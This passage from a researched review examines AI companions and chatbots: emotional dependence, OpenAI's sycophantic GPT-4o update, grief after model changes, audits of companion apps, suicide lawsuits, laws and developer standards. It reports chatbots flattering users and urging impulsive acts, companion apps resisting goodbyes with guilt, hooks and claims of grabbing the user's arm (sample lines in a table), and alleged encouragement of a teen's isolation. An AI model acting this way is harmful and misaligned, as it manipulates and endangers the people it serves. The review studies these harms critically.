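The records of the review's original search were lost, it does not claim to include every study, and it covered work only up to 2025. A lack of evidence for addiction also does not show that users are safe. Emotional dependence, as defined in the first section, requires only that reliance on a chatbot is hard to give up or displaces other support. The extra dinners alone in the French trial are a mild sign of displacement. Reports of grief after companies changed their chatbots, covered in the next section, suggest that some users have much stronger bonds than the average trial participant.

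### How a comforting habit can leave people lonelier

The results of trials that measured people right after a conversation are compatible with those of trials that ran for weeks. In an invented example, a man's nightly chat lowers his loneliness by 5 points out of 100 until he goes to bed. Because he stays in to chat, he gradually loses touch with friends, and his usual level of loneliness rises by half a point a week, or 13 points in six months. Each chat still makes him feel 5 points better, so he can reasonably report that the app helps, and because he is lonelier, he has more reason to open it.

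The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, about Folk and Dunn's study, makes a similar comparison in its title. Potato chips can be enjoyable and still spoil someone's appetite for dinner.

Users' judgements may not reveal the problem. In the Gallup survey, young people who coped with loneliness by scrolling online found it almost exactly as helpful as others found spending time with someone in person. Yet those with strong in-person friendships felt lonely less often. It is much easier for people to tell whether something has cheered them up than to notice a friendship that never formed because they stayed at home.

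If chatbots do harm mainly by displacing time with other people, the users most at risk are those who would otherwise have company. A first-year student who spends October evenings with a chatbot may miss the weeks when friendships form, while a housebound widow with one visitor a week gives up very little by talking to one on other days. Osmonbekov describes a New York pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness. The bioethicist Nancy Berlinger said that it could not replace the richness of relationships, "but it's not nothing".

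In the Character.AI survey, intense users with small social networks had the lowest well-being, which seems to suggest the opposite. Both findings could be true if isolated people are unhappy for other reasons and a chatbot does too little to make up for them. Or isolated users may need new relationships most, so even a small loss of motivation to seek them does lasting damage.

*The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, proposes that these systems intensify whatever emotional state users bring to them, so the same app may affect similar people differently. Someone recovering from a bad relationship might practise saying what she wants, while someone afraid of rejection might find another reason to avoid risking it. Interviews can suggest this pattern but can't establish it, because people are explaining their own lives in hindsight.

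A better test would randomly assign people who rarely see anyone to a chatbot, a weekly phone call from a volunteer, or both. If the people given both answered the calls less often than those given only the calls, that would be direct evidence that the chatbot displaces human contact for people who have little of it.

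## Products in use: incidents, audits, court cases and rules

In a trial, researchers decide which chatbot people use and for how long. Company records, audits and court filings cover products in everyday use, but they rarely include a comparison group, and companies decide much of what becomes public.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Two days later, the company changed the model's written instructions to limit the damage. The next day, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

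OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and the use of recent data. In an early assessment, OpenAI said these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought user feedback had probably made this worse, because feedback can favour agreeable replies. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI statement from the same week, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

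OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Automated tests of the model's behaviour looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test to check their concern, and it released the model because users had responded well.

This is the approval problem from the second section in a real product. OpenAI used approval both to train the model and to check the result, so the check was likely to have the same bias as the training. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, they will probably also like a flattering model when they try it for a few days.

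OpenAI has not published a test of the thumbs-up signal alone, so it is unclear how much of the change came from that signal. It also has not published figures on how sycophantic the model became or how many people acted on its bad advice. The episode is poor evidence that people want flattery in the long run, since user feedback helped persuade OpenAI to reverse the update. Users may have enjoyed single flattering replies but disliked repeated flattery, or the people who complained may not have been the ones who clicked thumbs-up.

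### Protests when OpenAI withdrew the model

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Many of them protested on X under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 of their posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. One user called the model "my safe haven".

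The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they can't show how common such attachment was. Some of the anger was also about how OpenAI had treated its customers. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), which used a later and much larger collection of posts, counted 8,548 about experiences with GPT-4o and 8,787 about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company.

OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days as an option for paying users, then withdrew it from ChatGPT for good on February 13, 2026. By then, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, according to OpenAI (2026). Fortune (2026) put this at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. That assumption is too low, because OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users that month. Each weekly user is active on at least one day of the week, so the daily average was at least 129 million. The percentage is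 also a poor measure of demand, since most users do not pay and could not choose GPT-4o.

Many protesters felt that the newer models had lost their empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this by sending the same scripted messages to GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini in 14 emotional scenarios. Average empathy scores were almost identical, at 8.73 out of 10 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis (9.20 compared with 8.41) but somewhat worse at avoiding risky advice (9.28 compared with 9.70). In a scenario about a self-harming minor, GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

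Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in safety behaviour for a loss of empathy, but their evidence is too weak to support this. An AI model did the scoring, using a tool that their own company makes. Average scores were close to 9 out of 10, which left little room for a difference to appear. They also tested the smallest GPT-5 model, with their own instructions, outside ChatGPT. Users may have noticed a real change in tone that the empathy scores did not capture.

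The protesters had become attached to the versions before and after the April update, not to the update itself, which lasted only a few days. Some of what they missed may still have been flattery, since OpenAI described GPT-5 as less sycophantic than GPT-4o and better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance.

### Grief after a companion changes

On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika then removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere, without warning. Companions that used to flirt with subscribers now answered "let's change the subject".

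*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) examined 12,793 posts from January and February 2023 in Reddit forums about Replika. Negative posts rose from 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. The share of negative posts did not rise in the same weeks of 2022, or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so the removal very probably caused the change. But total posts per day roughly quadrupled, so many complaints may have come from people who had previously seen no reason to post.

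De Freitas and colleagues also surveyed 101 Replika users, who felt closer to Replika than to a close friend, though not as close as to a close family member. In another survey, 120 users rated how much they would mourn various losses, giving Replika 64 out of 100, a favourite brand 47 and a pet 75. Both surveys recruited people through Replika's online communities, where devoted users are likely to gather.

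A later study by De Freitas and others compared this episode with the launch of GPT-5. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that the study covered 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT forums. Of the posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% of the Replika ones and 15% of the ChatGPT ones also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". These figures are based on the words in the posts, and no clinician assessed the writers.

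The rise may have been smaller for ChatGPT because users are less attached to a general assistant, or because OpenAI had announced GPT-5 in advance, while Replika's change came as a surprise.

Users who become attached to a companion can therefore be hurt by the company's decisions, including ones meant to protect people. Regulators had good reason to worry about children on Replika, but the company's abrupt response hurt adults who had done nothing wrong. The company partly reversed the change on March 24 by letting people who had joined before February 1 return to their old companions. Advance notice, a gradual change or a choice of versions might have prevented some of the distress.

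### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Goodbyes give a company an opportunity to keep a user a little longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, audited six popular companion apps to see how they responded to a goodbye. GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, then sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers did this 200 times per app and classified the replies. (The abstract refers to "real farewells", but no human user sent them.)

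The share of manipulative replies was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, gave no manipulative replies. It is a wellness app that belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose.

The most common tactic, in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the companion, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or ignored the goodbye. In about 13%, the companion acted as though it could physically stop the user from leaving.

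Users would see manipulative replies to a goodbye in fewer than 37.4% of conversations, because most people leave without saying goodbye. In three other sets of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell. If the same held on the five apps, about 4% to 9% of conversations would include a manipulative reply to a farewell. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations, so the heaviest users would probably see the most of these replies.

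It is unclear whether the companies intended this. They earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, which gives them a reason to want longer sessions. But a model trained on fiction could also act like a clingy lover without being designed to. The researchers talked to popular characters on Character.ai, PolyBuzz and Talkie, and users create many of Character.ai's characters. Either way, Flourish's record suggests that a company can prevent such replies.

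De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect on users by having 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies, and participants could leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterwards (seconds) | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
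|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hook: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

The hook multiplied the number of messages by about 16, slightly more than the "up to 14×" in the abstract. The increase is smaller than the ratio suggests, because people who received an ordinary farewell sent almost no messages. The hook kept people in the chat about 80 seconds longer. Participants had also said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so they had no pressing reason to leave.

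People who stayed because of the hook did so mainly out of curiosity. They did not expect to enjoy the rest of the conversation any more than people who received an ordinary farewell did. Others kept replying out of politeness, even when the companion had written that it grabbed their arm. Three-quarters of the people who wrote back after a manipulative reply repeated that they wanted to leave.

In another experiment, the hook worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, so it probably doesn't depend on rapport, at least over such short periods. It seems to rely on curiosity and good manners, which people also bring to conversations with strangers. The pleas for the companion's sake might work much better on someone who has confided in it for a year, but this experiment could not test that.

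The last column of the table matters most for companies. People said they would quit over the needy and controlling replies, but not over the hook, which was also the most effective. A company that tracked only session length and cancellations would therefore have good reason to keep the hook.

### What companies' usage records show

OpenAI and Anthropic have used software to search real conversations for emotional reliance, which lets them count rare cases without staff reading everyone's chats.

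| Source | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Weekly users with possible signs of heightened attachment | 0.15% |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Messages with such signs | 0.03% |
| Anthropic, spring 2025 | Conversations seeking emotional support, personal advice or company | 2.9% |
| Anthropic, spring 2025 | Conversations for companionship or roleplay | Under 0.5% |
| Anthropic, December 2025 | Conversations in which the user seemed attached to Claude | 0.08% |
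| Anthropic, December 2025 | Conversations in which the user seemed dependent on Claude | 0.04% |

The OpenAI figures come from *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI looked for signs that a user was attached to ChatGPT at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations, which is close to emotional dependence as defined in the first section. With 900 million weekly users, a rate of 0.15% would be about 1.35 million people.

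OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures a lot. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 0.10% of users are dependent and the software detects 80% of them, but also wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else. The measured rate would be 0.15%. Nearly half of the flagged users would be false alarms, and a fifth of the dependent users would be missing from the count.

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) began with about 4.5 million conversations. Anthropic used software to remove requests to write stories and similar content, along with shorter roleplays. Most of the remaining personal conversations were about coaching or relationships with other people. Users' messages tended to become slightly more positive as conversations went on, but Anthropic notes that this may be because people describe their problem first.

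These figures are shares of conversations, not of people. The share would be 2.9% even if every user had one personal conversation in 34. Anthropic did not follow individual users and so could not study dependence. It also warns that the results may not apply to apps built for companionship.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for those that might lead users to distorted beliefs, or to judgements and actions that are not really their own. They found severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, with higher rates in personal areas such as relationships. Moderate and severe cases became more frequent between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic does not know why, but people may have become more willing to raise sensitive subjects. The Decoder reports that signs of attachment, which Anthropic says include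 treating Claude as a romantic partner, appeared in about one conversation in 1,200.

Sycophancy is much more common than attachment in these records. Anthropic studied requests for personal guidance from March and April 2026, using a classifier to judge whether Claude was willing to disagree and speak frankly. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). The pattern fits the approval model, but it could also arise because people feel more strongly about relationships and faith than about other subjects.

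All these figures come from companies measuring their own products. Outsiders cannot check the conversations, and the two companies counted different things, so the table does not show which chatbot creates more dependence.

### Deaths and lawsuits

The most serious allegations against chatbots come from families of people who died by suicide. Their court filings can contain months of private messages that no survey would collect, but a complaint gives only one side of the story.

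In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, its founders and Google in a Florida federal court in October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died. She alleged that he had become dependent on a chatbot playing a fictional character, that it had romantic and sexual exchanges with him, and that its design contributed to his death. The defendants denied liability and argued, among other things, that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words as speech.

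In May 2025, the judge let most of the claims proceed and declined to rule at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The ruling did not establish what caused the death, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. In January 2026, the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, so the case will probably end without a finding on the cause.

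The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025 (*Raine v. OpenAI*). They allege that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, encouraged their son to depend on it, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information that helped him end his life. They also allege that OpenAI designed the product to increase engagement and rushed its safety testing. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It says that he had thought about suicide before he used ChatGPT, that he violated the terms of use by getting around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

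These accounts could both be partly true, since a chatbot might recommend a crisis line 100 times and still give a dangerous answer. OpenAI has acknowledged that its systems sometimes failed to behave as intended in sensitive situations, and said it needed to improve safeguards in long conversations, among other things. That acknowledgment is about the product in general and doesn't establish what happened in this case.

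Other families have brought similar claims. OpenAI said in *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) that a court had combined a number of mental health cases about ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. The company asked people to reserve judgement until the facts emerged. At that point no trial had tested the claims.

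Even if every allegation were true, lawsuits could not show how often chatbots contribute to suicide. Families sue when they have found the messages, suspect the chatbot and can get a lawyer, so many relevant deaths may never reach a court. There is also no count of similar people who used a chatbot and lived.

ChatGPT also has a very large number of vulnerable users. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Among so many people, some would die by suicide even if ChatGPT had no effect. Suppose a chatbot contributed to 50 deaths in a year and prevented 100 others by persuading people to call someone. Court cases might reveal some of the 50 deaths but none of the 100 that were prevented.

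A single well-documented case can still show that a failure is possible and how it happened. That can justify fixing it before anyone knows how often it happens. Engineers likewise investigate one aircraft crash without waiting for a large sample. The cases have also influenced products. Keeman and Keeman note that Character.AI announced restrictions on users under 18 in October 2025, after lawsuits over teenagers' suicides.

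### Laws on disclosure and companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to companion chatbots, which it defines broadly enough that some general-purpose chatbots may qualify. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is an AI. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

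SB 243 mainly protects users from false beliefs and from crises that the chatbot ignores. It does little about flattery, or about a companion that tries to keep users from leaving with lines like "before you go, I want to say one more thing". An earlier version of the bill would have restricted rewards designed to keep people engaged, but legislators removed that restriction. Judging by the label experiments, the law's reminders that the chatbot is an AI may weaken users' sense of connection more than they weaken the chatbot's influence.

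Another Californian law, AB 3030, covers the AI-drafted medical messages discussed in the section on labels. Since 2025, clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about their health have had to say so, but the law exempts messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed. A doctor who checks and signs an AI draft can therefore still send it without mentioning the AI, the arrangement that raised empathy ratings most.

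The European Union's AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Under the Act's timetable, this requirement has applied since August 2, 2026. A separate ban, in effect since February 2025, covers AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The ban addresses the worry about exploited rapport more directly than SB 243 does.

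However, the European ban applies only if the AI materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that keeps a user talking for an extra minute by making them feel guilty about leaving. It might cover a companion chatbot that led an isolated teenager to give up his friends, but a regulator would have to show that the chatbot's techniques were responsible, and the studies of long-term use show how hard that is.

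China's internet regulator went further in draft rules on human-like AI published in December 2025. Final rules appear to have taken effect in July 2026. The draft would have prohibited emotional manipulation and required providers to watch for signs of dependence, make emotional companionship services easy to leave, and remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. A rule against obstructing a user's exit would address the farewell tactics directly, and inspectors could use an audit like the one by De Freitas and colleagues to check compliance. Checking for dependence is harder and may require companies to monitor very private conversations.

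Replika is the clearest example of a regulator changing an AI companion's behaviour, since the company removed erotic roleplay within days of the Italian order. Boles reports that Italy later fined Replika's parent company 5 million euros and that the app remains banned there. From July 2027, SB 243 will require operators to report how often they referred users to crisis services, but those reports won't show whether people became less dependent.

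### Developers' own standards

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company intends its models to behave. In October 2025 OpenAI made explicit that models should support users' relationships with other people. In October 2026, in "An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI", it reorganised the document around five values, including honesty, human agency and care. Anthropic's equivalent is its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. Under the constitution, Claude should avoid flattery and even white lies, and should not encourage engagement or reliance that does not serve the user's real interests. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

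Anthropic considers a user's reliance on Claude acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. This is a sensible way to handle conflicts between what users want now and their long-term interests, but it is hard to apply during a conversation. A widower who talks to Claude every night might endorse the habit because it helps him sleep, or because he no longer imagines an alternative.

Written standards do not guarantee the behaviour they describe. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy before the April 2025 update, but the company had no test that could have stopped the release.

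Some evidence suggests that training models to meet such standards works. OpenAI estimated that an October 2025 update to GPT-5 made replies that broke its guidelines on emotional reliance about 80% less common in real use. When a user said they preferred talking to AI over people, for example, the company wanted the model to thank them, explain that it was there to add to their relationships, not replace them, and ask what made people harder to talk to.

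Mental health experts may see a smaller improvement than automated tests do. On 507 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, experts found 42% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o. In an automated test, compliance rose from 50% with the previous GPT-5 to 97% with the new model. The two comparisons used different conversations and different older models, so they can't show how much of the gap came from the judges. In reviews of this kind, experts agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable.

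Anthropic used its records of personal guidance to create training data for newer models. It reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance, and that the improvement extended to other subjects. Both companies measured the models' replies and not what happened to users. To learn whether the changes reduced dependence, they could give the next such update to a random half of willing users first, and ask both halves some months later how much time they spent with other people.
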